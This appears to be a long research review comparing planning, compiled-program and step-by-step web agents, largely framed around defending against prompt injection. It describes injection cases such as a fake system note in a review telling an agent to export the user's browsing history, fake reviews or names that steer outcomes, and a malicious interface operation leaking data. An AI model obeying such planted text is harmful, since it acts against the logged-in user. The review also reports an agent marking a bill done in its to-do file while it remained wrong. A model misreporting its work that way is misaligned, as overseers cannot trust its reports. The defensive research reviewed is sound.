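Zambrano and colleagues credit planning with every success on the 158 tasks, because no run without a plan had solved them. But more runs without a plan would probably have solved a few of them, since the number of unsolved tasks fell from 188 after one run with each model to 158 after five. The 158 may also include many of WebArena's ambiguous or wrongly scored tasks, which agents tend to fail whatever they do.

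The clearest sign that plans mattered comes from combining different models. Gemini solved nine tasks when it followed its own numbered lists and 17 when it followed lists written by GPT 4.1-mini. The models date from 2025, and success rates would be very different today, but there's no obvious reason why plan quality would have stopped mattering.

Plans also did some harm. Every model had solved 14 of the tasks on every attempt without a plan, but Qwen failed two of these on all five runs when it followed its own narratives. Zambrano and colleagues report that executors sometimes got stuck looking for the exact words or page section given in a plan when a more flexible search would have worked.

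Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a cleaner test of a static plan. They had an agent write a plan once and reuse it on every run, then compared its results with those of the same agent at temperature zero without a plan. The table shows how many tasks each of the three smaller models solved on all three runs.

| Model | Normal randomness | Temperature zero | Temperature zero with a fixed plan |
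|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

The plan helped Qwen recover what it had lost at temperature zero, made almost no difference to OpenCUA and made UI-TARS worse. These are small models, and a stronger one might follow a plan better, but these results give no evidence that a fixed plan makes runs reliable by itself.

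Plans based on earlier runs did better with some models. The researchers gave a model records of earlier runs of a task, with the correct verdict on each, and had it write a plan for the next attempt. After two rounds, GPT-5 solved 65.1% of tasks on all three runs, up from 57.6%, and Kimi's figure rose from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell slightly, from 67.3% to 66.2%. Unlike a plan written from the first screenshot, such a plan can mention a button that the agent overlooked in earlier runs. But someone must first run the task several times and know which runs succeeded, so the method suits a repeated task, such as a weekly report, better than a single purchase.

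### A full plan against no plan

Shahnovsky and Dror compared a step-by-step agent with one that first wrote a complete plan. Both used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a lot of randomness in their choices. The step-by-step agent succeeded on 38.41% of the 812 WebArena tasks, and the agent with the plan succeeded on 36.29%.

This difference of about 17 tasks could easily be chance, and there are reasons to doubt both totals. The paper also reports success rates for each of five sites, and none is higher than 13%, so their weighted average cannot be 38%. Zambrano and colleagues measured the same model at 17.9% on 381 WebArena tasks, although with different agent software.

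The comparison between sites also has errors. The table lists success rates on the shop of 2.51% for the planning agent and 5.00% for the step-by-step agent, but gives the change as an improvement of 4 points. On the map site, the planning agent scored higher, but the table shows a decline. Shahnovsky and Dror suggest that plans help on shops because product pages have a regular layout. That may be true, but in their own results the planning agent succeeded less often on the shop than the step-by-step agent.

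Their measures of how the agents worked are more informative. For several of these measures, a language model matches the agents' steps to those in records of people doing 794 of the tasks.

| Measure | Step by step | Full plan |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the person's steps that the agent also took | 82% | 58% |
| Actions that matched what the agent had just said it would do | 82% | 89% |
| Actions that did not repeat the previous one | 79% | 81% |
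| Departures from the person's path that the agent recovered from | 36% | 31% |
| Share of required items found, in tasks that asked for several | 22% | 12% |
| Average number of steps (people took 7.9) | 15.0 | 20.2 |

The agent with a full plan took more steps and missed more of the steps people took, partly because it wrote the plan after seeing only the first page. For a task that involved walking from MIT to Harvard, a person typed in the two places, chose "Foot" and pressed "Go". The plan left out choosing "Foot" because the model hadn't yet seen that the map was set to another mode of travel.

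The planning agent did better on the second measure, which Shahnovsky and Dror call element accuracy. This measure compares each action with what the model announced immediately before it, so an agent could score 100% without following any of its plan. A mismatch often meant that the model had written the command in the wrong format or that the click had failed for no visible reason.

The experiment also can't show what would happen if an agent had to stick to its plan, because the planning agent was instructed to follow the plan but "always adapt to new information from observations". Both agents chose every action based on the current page, and the planning agent also had the plan in its prompt as advice.

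### Do agents follow their plans?

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a model write a plan, put it in the prompt of an ordinary ReAct agent and checked whether the run contained the plan's steps in the right order. They allowed extra actions between the steps. Depending on the model, agents kept to the order in 42% to 68% of WebArena runs and 28% to 45% of runs on Mind2Web tasks.

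Agents followed longer plans much less often. On WebArena, Qwen3.6 followed 59% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% of plans with more than ten. A long plan gives an agent more chances to leave out a step or swap two, and the drop is roughly what one would expect if each step carried some risk of this. But users would most like to know the path in advance when a task is long.

Departing from the plan is often right. An agent that notices the map is set to driving should choose "Foot" whether or not the plan includes that step, and an agent that finds the best headphones sold out should go back to the list. Oota and colleagues' check allows such additions, but it doesn't distinguish a sensible change of order from a careless one. The check does show that a person who reads the plan beforehand can't rely on it to describe what the agent will do.

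A progress record written in prose has the same weakness. In one of Shi and colleagues' cases, Claude Opus 4.6 created a bill, noticed that the date was a day early and set out to correct it. Forty-one steps later, it marked the bill as finished in its to-do file. Its final report gave the correct date, but the bill still had the wrong one. The file contained only the model's own description of its work, and no software checked it against the accounts.

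Plans can still strongly help or hurt a model's performance. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs by programming agents with eight variations of a plan. A poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan, and adding relevant steps early on could also lower performance when they didn't fit the model's usual way of solving the problem. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines from their training. The study covered programming tasks, not web tasks, but its results fit the finding that Gemini solved nearly twice as many hard tasks with another model's lists as with its own.

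A written plan therefore guides the model without binding it. A good plan can help the agent succeed more often and perhaps make its runs more alike, though the evidence for greater consistency is weak. But the model still chooses each action, and the harness carries out any action it supports. If a headphone-shopping plan ends with "Add to Cart" but a review leads the model to choose "Buy now", the harness will press "Buy now". Preventing this requires software outside the model that stores the plan and blocks any action not in it.

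## Programs written before the agent sees the site

In a compile-then-execute system, a language model writes a complete program for the user's request before any software opens the website, and an interpreter then runs it. The interpreter performs only the steps in the program, so if there is no step for buying, no review on the site can make it buy anything. Piet and colleagues argued in May 2026 that web agents should work this way by default, mainly to protect against prompt injection. Chow and colleagues, a UC Berkeley team with some of the same members, later published a working system called Baya.

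### The argument from prompt injection

The case for fixing the program in advance has four steps:

1. A web page mixes text from the site's owner with text from strangers, who can post a review without breaking into the shop or the user's computer.
2. A ReAct agent reads this text at the moment it chooses an action.
3. The text can therefore change the click. One of Piet and colleagues' examples is a fake system note that tells the agent to open the settings page and export the user's browsing history, and adds that the user has authorised this. The agent is logged in as the user, so the site will comply.
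4. If the program already exists when the text arrives, the text can't add a step to it. It can only supply values that the program compares, counts or passes on.

How often text written by strangers redirects an agent depends on the model. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports that planted text diverted six frontier models in 25% of tasks on average, with rates from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones resist simple attacks better.

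Piet and colleagues doubt that training can solve the problem, because attackers adapt to each defence and a ReAct agent has to let what it reads affect what it does next. Even if the agent has ignored a thousand malicious reviews, its design still permits it to obey the next one.

They also considered software that watches the agent and blocks suspicious actions. Someone would have to write rules for every situation, and a person would have to decide the cases the rules missed, but people get into the habit of clicking "approve".

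The argument assumes that the site's owner and the model's developer are honest. Piet and colleagues think this is reasonable because neither has much to gain from attacking its own users. A fraudulent shop could cheat a compiled program, just as it could cheat a person.

### What a stranger can still change

Fixing the program prevents control-flow hijacking but not outcome manipulation. Piet and colleagues compare hijacking to running an attacker's code on someone else's computer, and outcome manipulation to changing a value in a program the owner wrote.

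Suppose a review of a $2,000 pair of headphones contains an instruction to ignore the user's budget. A program that checks whether the price is below $200 will still reject the headphones, because the review's text doesn't affect the comparison. But fake reviews praising the second-best pair under $200 may lead the program to choose it over the best one. Piet and colleagues don't count this as an attack on the agent, because the same reviews would fool a human shopper.

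Some programs have to use a model to interpret text, and the wording of that text can then affect the outcome again. In one example from Piet and colleagues, a program approves a proposed code change if a model judges it valid. The model has no tools and can only return its verdict, but an attacker who manipulates that verdict into a "yes" gets the change approved without adding a step to the program. The protection is therefore most useful when the user's task is harmless, such as summarising reviews, and less useful when the task includes approving, deleting or paying.

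### From CaMeL to the web

The design comes from CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 for agents that work with tools such as email and calendars. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model writes the plan from the user's request alone. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

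The policy check can also prevent some outcome manipulation. If the plan would send a file to an address that came from a stranger's email, the interpreter can refuse. Baya has no equivalent check, and Chow and colleagues exclude outcome manipulation from their security goal.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, while only slightly reducing the number of tasks completed. Its plans use a subset of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even this subset has features, such as values whose type can change during a run, that make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

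Foerster and colleagues, whose screen-reading programs build on CaMeL, measured how much harder planning becomes when the effect of a click depends on the page. Their plans for operating a screen averaged 213 lines, with 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo. About half of each screen plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

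Foerster and colleagues report that their system keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. The figure comes from 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved as an ordinary agent, of which the system solved 62 at least once in five attempts. With one attempt at each task, it solved 31, or 28%, which is closer to what a user would experience.

### Typed website interfaces

Piet and colleagues conclude that what's missing is a better interface, one that lists a site's operations by what they achieve, such as "search products" or "add to cart". Baya's version gives every operation f a contract with four parts, C(f) = (Σ, P, Q, E). Chow and colleagues use a shop's product search as their example:

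| Part | What it records | For product search |
|---|---|---|
| Σ, the signature | Inputs and outputs, with their types | Takes a search text and returns a list of products, each with an ID, name, price, stock status, rating and address |
| P, preconditions | What must be true beforehand | The text is not empty, and the login is valid if the catalogue needs one |
| Q, postconditions | What comes back and what changes on the site | Matching products, most relevant first, and no change to the site |
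| E, errors | How the operation can fail | A login error; if nothing matches, it returns an empty list |

Sites' documentation often leaves out such details. The test shop's documentation lists product options as optional in add-to-cart requests, but requests for clothes or shoes fail without a size and colour. A ReAct agent can find this out by trying, but a program written in advance must already include the extra step.

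The shop's search API also accepts only exact product titles, so it can't handle a request to reorder "the makeup removal kit I bought in summer 2022", although the website's search box can. Chow and colleagues filled such gaps with browser scripts, which they put behind the same interface. A compiled program calls "search products" the same way whether the operation sends a request to the server or types into a search box.

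Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing*, propose much the same interface and call its operations "web verbs". They also discuss how much each verb should do. If one verb handles an entire purchase, the agent can't compare products before paying, but if verbs are as small as clicks, the agent again needs long sequences of actions.

Jiang and colleagues' best example is a request to rank hotels in Anchorage by their total distance to several museums. With a verb for directions, the program looks up the distance from each hotel to each museum and adds them up. A browser agent instead entered the museums as stops on a single route and used its length, which looked plausible but was not the total requested.

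They wrote verbs for more than ten sites and report that all of their complex tasks, more than a hundred, succeeded. A perfect score is less surprising when the same people build the verbs and select the tasks. They describe only two comparisons with a browser agent.

### How Baya handles a task

Baya processes each request in stages:

1. People prepare the site. Before any task, Chow and colleagues wrote interfaces by hand for a shop, its administration panel, GitLab and a forum.
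2. A model writes the program. It works inside a coding tool such as Claude Code and receives the user's request, the account name and a catalogue of operations. It searches the catalogue and opens only the contracts it needs, because GitLab's full list alone takes up 1.8 megabytes. It has no access to the site, the internet or any passwords.
3. The model tests the program on mock data. It writes tests that imitate the site's responses, including failed requests, empty results, missing fields and unreadable dates. The tests also check that the program looks up ID numbers instead of assuming them.
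4. A separate process runs the program on the live site. This process has the login details.
5. If the run fails, the model gets a restricted error message and rewrites the program. It can do this up to three times.

Mock tests can only catch faults that someone could foresee from the documentation. In one of Chow and colleagues' examples, the documentation for a wishlist marks the quantity as optional, so the program leaves it out and passes its tests. But the live site rejects the request. The program reports the error and stops, and the model writes a new version that includes the quantity.

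The error message is the only information that the model writing the programs receives from the live site, so it is also the obvious route for an attack. Baya's interface may report that a field is missing or a login has failed, but it must not include a product description, a username or any other content from the site. The program can log only the number of results it found, not their content. The security guarantee therefore depends on whoever built the interface enforcing these limits. If one operation reports an error by repeating the product name that caused it, a seller can use that name to get text to the model. Chow and colleagues treat this as a breach of the contract and outside the attacks they defend against.

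For the headphones request, the compiled program might look like this:

```
products = search_products("noise-cancelling headphones")
suitable = products where
    in_stock is true
    and rating is known
    and price < 200
    and name is similar to "noise-cancelling headphones"
log(count(suitable))
if suitable is empty:
    return "not found"
```

best = the suitable product with the highest rating
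options = get_options(best.id)
choice = the first available value for each option
result = add_to_cart(best.id, quantity = 1, choice)
if result is an error:
    report the error and stop
return best.name
```

This program handles two cases that the four-line version could not, a sold-out product and a shop that requires a choice of colour, because the contracts include stock and options. It would still ignore the number of reviews behind a rating, because the search results don't include it. A seller's instruction in a product's name would have no effect, since the program only compares the name with the search text. But a seller who lists a carrying case as "noise-cancelling headphones" might get it into the cart.

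The similarity check compares spelling, so it would probably reject a pair listed as "ANC headphones". The program could call a model instead, but only 13 of the 627 programs Baya generated (2.1%) contained such a call, while 105 used spelling-based matching. Piet and colleagues had estimated that about a fifth of WebArena's tasks would need a model to interpret text, so some of Baya's programs may have compared spelling where judgement was needed.

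### Results on ordinary tasks

Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two ReAct agents on 581 tasks from WebArena Verified. One agent had the same interface descriptions as Baya, and the other had only a browser. Baya's lead over the agent with the descriptions averaged 11.1 points across three models but varied widely from site to site. Each cell of the table shows Baya's success rate first, then the success rate of the agent with the descriptions.

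| Site | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab (154 tasks) | 92.9% / 77.3% | 85.1% / 75.3% | 72.1% / 72.1% |
| Shop (171) | 71.3% / 50.3% | 74.3% / 70.8% | 62.0% / 69.0% |
| Shop administration (150) | 81.3% / 64.7% | 70.7% / 86.0% | 78.7% / 89.3% |
| Forum (106) | 84.0% / 38.7% | 86.8% / 42.5% | 83.0% / 43.4% |
| All sites (581) | 81.9% / 59.0% | 78.5% / 70.7% | 72.8% / 70.4% |

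Much of Baya's lead comes from the forum, where it completed 85% of tasks and the ReAct agent completed 42%. On the other three sites together, Baya averaged 76% and the ReAct agent 72%. With Claude, Baya completed 85 more of the 475 tasks on those sites than the ReAct agent did, but it completed two fewer with Gemini and 28 fewer with GPT-5.6 Luna.

On the forum, ReAct completed 132 of 318 attempts with the interface descriptions, compared with 137 with the browser alone. The same descriptions raised its success considerably on GitLab. It isn't clear why they didn't help on the forum.

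ReAct won on the shop with GPT-5.6 Luna and on the administration panel with both Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna. Chow and colleagues explain that some jobs take fewer steps on the website than through the API. To reorder an item on the website, a person opens the order history and clicks "Reorder". Through the API, a program has to find the customer's ID, identify the right order, create a cart, add the item, supply the delivery and billing details, and submit the order. Each of these requests can fail.

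Baya did better where a task required exact filtering. One task asked how many orders a customer had completed in the past four months and how much that customer had spent. The ReAct agent filtered by date and status but not by customer, and it reported someone else's figures without detecting the error. Baya's program included all three conditions, and its tests checked the query before the run.

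Several features of the comparison favoured Baya. Chow and colleagues stopped the ReAct agents after 30 steps but allowed another step-by-step system in the study 120. Baya's model worked inside a full coding tool and could write up to four versions of a program, while the ReAct agents called the models directly. Chow and colleagues also filled gaps in the interfaces by looking for functions relevant to the tasks, so an interface for an unfamiliar site would probably be less complete.

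All three models are mid-range, so the results don't show whether the most capable models would benefit. Jiang and colleagues argue that stronger models will still need typed operations, because errors accumulate over long sequences of clicks and the agent has to remember more and more. But Baya's overall lead over ReAct was 22.9 points with Claude and only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The 2.4-point lead is a difference of 14 tasks, which could easily be chance.

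### Does the gain come from fixing the plan or from writing code?

An earlier version of Baya wrote its plans in JSON, a structured data format. Each plan listed the operations to call, their inputs, their order and how each result fed into the next. A fixed program then carried out the plan using a limited set of commands for filtering, looping and branching. JSON plans fix the control flow in advance as firmly as Python programs do, so they help separate the effect of fixing the plan from the effect of writing code.

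| System | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, browser only | 55.1% | 162,000 | 60 s | $0.16 |
| JSON plan | 59.0% | 201,000 | 82 s | $0.73 |
| ReAct with interface descriptions | 66.7% | 673,000 | 87 s | $0.34 |
| Python program | 77.8% | 1,370,000 | 327 s | $0.70 |

The JSON plans did worse overall than ReAct with interface descriptions, so fixing the plan doesn't by itself raise the success rate. Claude completed more tasks with JSON plans than with ReAct (65% against 59%), but Gemini completed fewer (63% against 71%), as did GPT-5.6 Luna (49% against 70%).

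Python programs beat JSON plans with every model on every site. With Claude, the gain was 28 points on the administration panel and 22 on the shop, where tasks often require a program to go through many pages of records, look up identifiers and rank the results. Chow and colleagues conclude that code can express this logic and their JSON format couldn't. On the forum, however, Claude and Gemini completed 82% and 86% of tasks with JSON plans, almost as many as with programs, so code doesn't explain Baya's large lead over ReAct there.

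The Python version also used nearly seven times as many tokens as the other version and took four times as long, partly because it writes and runs tests. Success in the table rises with the number of tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra work rather than from the choice of language.

A fairer comparison would be with a free-acting agent that works in the same coding tool, with the same number of tokens, but can look at the site while it writes and tests its code. Without that comparison, the results don't show whether finalizing the program before the run helps or hurts success, though it has a clear security benefit.

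Piet and colleagues expected compiled programs to use less time and fewer tokens while running, because a ReAct agent has to interpret the page and choose an action at every step. They also warned that writing the programs adds overhead before the run. With Baya, this overhead outweighed the savings on a new task, which cost twice as much and took almost four times as long as with ReAct and interface descriptions.

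Baya compares better on price when a task is repeated. Nearly all of its programs make no model calls while running, so rerunning a saved program costs almost nothing in model fees. Three runs of a saved program would cost about $0.70, compared with $1.03 for three ReAct runs. Baya would become cheaper than the browser-only agent on the fifth run. It therefore suits a repeated task, such as a weekly sales report, much better than a one-off task, such as buying headphones.

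### Results under attack

Chow and colleagues tested security with WASP, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in GitLab issues and forum posts. They ran 84 attack cases with three models, replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with DeepSeek V4 Flash. None of the attacks influenced Baya. The published attack success rates are 16.2% for ReAct with interface descriptions and 25.5% for ReAct with only a browser.

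These rates count every run in which the planted text influenced any of the agent's actions. Attacks achieved their goal much less often, and with only one combination of model, site and agent, where they succeeded in two of 36 cases (5.6%). Those were the only completed attacks in about 500 ReAct runs.

Two other teams consider WASP's attacks too weak to test a defence. *ceLLMate* (2025) points out that WASP's fixed attack texts rarely succeed from start to finish, and instead uses scripts that behave like an agent under an attacker's full control. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, report that the original attacks no longer work against recent models. They wrote stronger ones, with less conspicuous titles and a task that forced the agent to read the planted text carefully. A model wrote some of the texts, revising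 its attack after each failure. These attacks succeeded in 17% of cases against an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4, with a margin of error of eight percentage points.

A weak benchmark matters less for Baya than for a defence that works by recognising malicious text. Baya's planning model never reads the page, so more persuasive text there wouldn't affect the program. The 0% result mainly confirms that Chow and colleagues built what they described. A more demanding test would attack the parts that Baya has to rely on, such as the error messages and the descriptions of operations.

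Baya's protection came with lower task completion in some of these tests. With Claude on the forum, it completed the user's task in 61.1% of cases, while ReAct completed 91.7% with interface descriptions and 100% with only a browser. With DeepSeek on GitLab, Baya completed 50%, compared with 77.7% and 92% for the two ReAct agents. With Gemini on the forum, Baya did better than both, completing 77.8% compared with 27.8% and 50%. Each site had only two different user tasks, repeated with many attacks, so these percentages are less informative than they seem. Baya's 50%, for example, could mean that its program for one of the two tasks never worked.

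Claude with interface descriptions also resisted every attack in the test when it ran as an ordinary ReAct agent. Switching it to Baya would have lowered its success rate on the forum by 31 points without stopping any more of these attacks. The reason to switch would be to protect against attacks that nobody has written yet.

### Who builds and maintains the interfaces?

The $0.70 per task doesn't include the work of writing the interfaces. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the work as a one-time step for each site, followed by maintenance as the site changes. They suggest that an agent could do most of it by exploring a site from an account with few permissions, recording the requests the site sends, and turning them into operations for people to review.

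Piet and colleagues warn that an agent exploring a live site to build an interface reads text written by strangers, so a malicious review could influence the interface. For example, an operation called "get reviews" might also send the user's data to an attacker, and every program that used it would do the same. They recommend building interfaces from the site's source code or from traffic recorded on test accounts, checking automatically that each operation makes only the requests it declares, and having a person audit the result. They don't yet know how to do this for many sites.

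*ActionEngine* (2026) replaces the handwritten interface with a stored memory of the site, which a model uses to write a whole program before the run. If the memory contains text that strangers wrote, it needs the same checks.

Baya also has the same maintenance problem as older pipelines. Some of its operations use browser scripts that rely on locators, so a site redesign can break them. Jiang and colleagues respond that one maintained script can serve many agents and users, whereas browser agents have to work out the same page again on every run. They also propose a label that site owners would attach to important elements and promise not to change.

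Site owners may have little reason to help, since many earn money from advertisements that agents don't look at. Jiang and colleagues expect independent developers to write the first operations, much as they write browser extensions, and site owners to follow if enough customers use agents. They add that an operation can pause for the user to confirm a choice, which leaves room for consent and advertising.

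WebMCP, a proposed web standard, would let a site offer structured tools to agents and label its forms for them (Google, 2026). In June, Google invited developers to join a trial in its Chrome browser. The trial isn't evidence that many shops will adopt WebMCP, and the tools may still lack the detailed contracts that a compiled program needs.

Even with a complete interface, the program can handle only what its author anticipated. In one of Piet and colleagues' examples, a user looks for a project called "COVID location tracker", but the search returns nothing because the project's description doesn't contain the word "tracker". A ReAct agent would try a shorter phrase, whereas a compiled program may report that the project doesn't exist. Baya wouldn't repair this, because it accepts an empty result as a valid answer.

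Piet and colleagues suggest asking the user about unclear requests before compiling, training models to write programs with more fallbacks, and running several versions of a program when the task only reads data. Running several versions would work for the COVID search but not for a purchase, since two versions might both buy something.

### Hiding the untrusted text instead

Nikolić and colleagues object that typed interfaces require too much work for each site, and propose a way to keep the ReAct loop. Their system, Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), replaces the parts of a page that strangers wrote with labelled placeholders, such as "user comment", before the agent sees the page. To learn something from a hidden part, the agent sends a question to a second model and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a list. The answer may be wrong, but it can't contain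 an instruction to visit an attacker's site.

UCM is a counterexample to part of Piet and colleagues' argument. They dismissed hiding untrusted text as impractical because so many tasks require reading it. UCM lets the agent ask questions about such text and still choose its actions one at a time, while the model that chooses them never reads the text.

On GitLab with Claude Sonnet 4.6, UCM and Baya both withstood all 48 attacks, but Baya completed 143 of the 154 ordinary tasks, compared with 116 for UCM. UCM averaged $4.01 and 469 seconds per task. Nikolić and colleagues measured much smaller extra costs on their own test sites, at most 1.84 times those of an undefended agent, but they reported medians, which hide the expensive runs that continue until the step limit.

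Some tasks require text that strangers wrote, such as a GitLab user's feature request, and can't be answered with a yes or a number. UCM's agent can then request the text, but the user has to read and approve it before the agent receives it. In Nikolić and colleagues' tests, UCM with this option completed as many tasks as an undefended agent.

Outcome manipulation remains possible in UCM too. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite Marko to the project "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the agent, so it asks the second model whether each project on the list is "dotfiles". An attacker who can add a project to the list may be able to give it a name that makes the second model answer yes, and the agent then invites Marko to the wrong project.

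UCM needs some preparation, though less than Baya. Nikolić and colleagues used 15 to 30 rules for each of three large sites to specify which parts to hide. A model could write most of these rules from the page's structure alone, although it missed some untrusted parts on GitLab and Booking.com. When the researchers deliberately created such a gap by leaving one GitLab field unmasked, 6% of their strengthened attacks succeeded.

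## Which web tasks need decisions made along the way

The content of web pages can determine which item a task acts on, and sometimes also which steps the task requires. When a user wants the best-rated headphones under $200 in the cart, the pages determine which product to add, but the steps are the same for any product. When a user asks an agent to find an email from the boss and follow its instructions, the steps depend on the email. The boss might want a hotel booking, a corrected spreadsheet or a reply, so nobody can write down the steps before reading it.

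### Three classes of task

Piet and colleagues sort tasks by whether someone could write a program for each one in advance, using only the user's request and a description of the site's operations. They assume the site's interface has an operation for everything a user can do there.

| Class | How the task works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain program ("safe") | Ordinary code does all the work | Add the best-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to the cart |
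| Program with a model that only interprets text ("safe with influence") | Code fixes the operations, and a model without tools reads text and returns a value | Summarise the reviews of the best-rated headphones |
| Task that needs replanning | Text found during the run determines the operations | Read my emails and complete all the action items in them |

"Safe" here means safe from control-flow hijacking, not from outcome manipulation.

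Some tasks are hard to classify because their class depends on how the site organises its data as well as on the request. One of Piet and colleagues' examples is to find the cheapest dock with at least 11 slots. Sellers describe the slots in different ways, so the program needs a model to extract the number. If the shop stored that number in its own field, a plain program would be enough.

The email task can also change class if the user instead asks the agent to accept every meeting invitation from the boss and file every invoice. The emails still determine which operations the agent performs, but the user has named all the options. Chow and colleagues point out that a compiled program can handle such a task if its author specifies the possible operations and branches in advance. A user can therefore sometimes make replanning unnecessary by wording the request more precisely.

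### Counting the tasks in WebArena

Six annotators judged that a plain program could do 81% of WebArena's tasks, that 19% needed a model to interpret text, and that none needed replanning. For each site, one annotator labelled all the tasks, and then the whole group reviewed the labels and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

These percentages are based on 860 tasks, although WebArena has 812, probably because some tasks use two sites and were counted once for each. *SkillAny* (2026) lists 764 tasks that use only one site, which leaves 48 that use more than one. The table compares *SkillAny*'s counts with the annotators'.

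| Site | Tasks in the annotation | Single-site tasks | Difference | Annotated tasks that need a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 192 | 187 | 5 | 20% |
| Shop administration | 184 | 182 | 2 | 18% |
| Forum | 129 | 106 | 23 | 18% |
| GitLab | 204 | 180 | 24 | 9% |
| Map | 128 | 109 | 19 | 21% |
| Wikipedia | 23 | 0 | 23 | 91% |
| Total | 860 | 764 | 96 | 19% |

The difference of 96 is twice 48, so the annotators seem to have counted each two-site task once under each site. The Wikipedia row fits this explanation. *Web$hell* reports that 23 WebArena tasks require Wikipedia, and all of them must also use another site because none is on the single-site list.

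The double counting slightly inflates the share of tasks that need a model, because 21 of the 23 Wikipedia tasks need one. If the annotators gave each task the same label both times, the true share is between 14% and 17%. The number of tasks that need replanning is still zero.

That zero is less impressive than it looks because the annotators judged only whether someone could write a program, not whether the program would work. By that standard, a plain program counts as handling a request for "furnture products", one of Piet and colleagues' examples, even if it searches for the misspelled word and finds nothing. In practice, Baya completed 77.8% of its tasks.

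The annotation also doesn't include an agreement rate between people who independently labelled the same task. That rate would show how clear the boundaries between the classes are.

### What real sites offer

All 129 forum tasks would suit a program if the forum's own interface were complete, but it supports only 33% of them. Someone would have to add the missing operations before a program could do the other 86 or so.

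Sites with much larger APIs also have gaps. On GitLab, for example, users can generate a token for an RSS feed only on the website. The shop's administration panel shows reports on best-selling items and popular search terms, but its API doesn't provide them.

Piet and colleagues think the main obstacle to using programs is this gap, rather than a need to replan. That is a reasonable conclusion about WebArena, but it applies to the wider web only if WebArena's tasks resemble what people want agents to do.

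### Does WebArena represent the web?

Zhou and colleagues chose WebArena's sites by looking through about 200 examples from their own browser histories and picking the four most prominent categories. Annotators explored each site for a few minutes before writing requests for it. They wrote the requests as templates with blanks, such as a product name, and filled in each template several ways to produce different tasks. Zhou and colleagues count 812 tasks from 241 templates. Each task needed an automatic check of the result.

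This procedure favours tasks a program can do. People who have just explored a site tend to ask for things it offers. Tasks from one template often need the same operations with different values, although Zhou and colleagues note that the paths can differ. Automatic checks also favour requests with a definite result. Only 48 of the 812 tasks (6%) involve more than one site.

Benchmarks for agent security have a similar bias. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo required planning during the run. In one of the other 91, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a named file, which takes two predictable steps, reading the file and sending the money.

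Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning. CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance, completed far fewer of them than an undefended agent. The tasks also contain instructions that an agent should follow, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first.

Li and colleagues selected the 60 tasks because they require replanning, so the tasks don't show how often replanning is necessary in general. Some of the surprises may also be foreseeable. If a site's interface lists a valid login as a precondition for checkout, as Baya's contracts can, a program can log in before it reaches checkout. The share of tasks that need replanning is zero in WebArena and 100% in AgentDyn, largely because of how people wrote the tasks. A better estimate would require a random sample of what users ask their agents to do.

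### Research, where each search depends on the last

Open-ended research is the clearest example of a task whose path nobody can plan in advance. Suppose a user wants to know who designed a pair of headphones seen in a film, but remembers only part of the plot. The agent has to identify the film, then the headphones, then the manufacturer and finally the designer. It can't write the second search until it has the result of the first.

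BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions with this kind of difficulty. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions to be hard to solve but easy to check, and confirmed that existing models couldn't answer them. BrowseComp therefore also has a selection bias towards questions that simple searches can't answer.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave every system 830 of the questions and the same collection of about 100,000 documents to search. GPT-5 answered 55.9% correctly with a keyword search tool and 70.1% with a tool that matches by meaning. With the second tool, GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question, while GPT-4.1 made about nine and answered 35.4% correctly.

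The extra searches probably helped GPT-5, but it is also a stronger model. Every model in this comparison chose its own searches, so the results don't show how well a fixed procedure would have done. Newer scores on the original questions also need some caution. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that the questions and answers increasingly appear in papers and logs, where models may have seen them.

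Deep-research systems, which make many searches and then write an answer or report, can use a fixed pipeline or a free-acting agent. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) distinguishes systems that follow a search procedure written by developers from those that learn a search strategy through training. Direct comparisons of fixed and free search give mixed results.

Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, compared a fixed pipeline for finding documents with a model that decided when and how to search. They scored each system from 0 to 100 by how high it ranked the relevant documents. The free model, which could choose whether and how to rewrite a question, did slightly better than a pipeline that had to rewrite every question before searching, averaging 55.6 against 52.8.

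In another test, the pipeline reordered its results with a separate ranking model and scored 49.5, while the free model scored 43.9. The free model could search again if it rated the results inadequate, but it did so only 10% of the time, and about half of the documents from those repeat searches were ones it had already retrieved. It had no access to the ranking model, so the gap may come from the ranking model rather than from the fixed order of steps. The questions also had only one to three relevant documents on average, so there was little need for the long chains of searches that BrowseComp requires.

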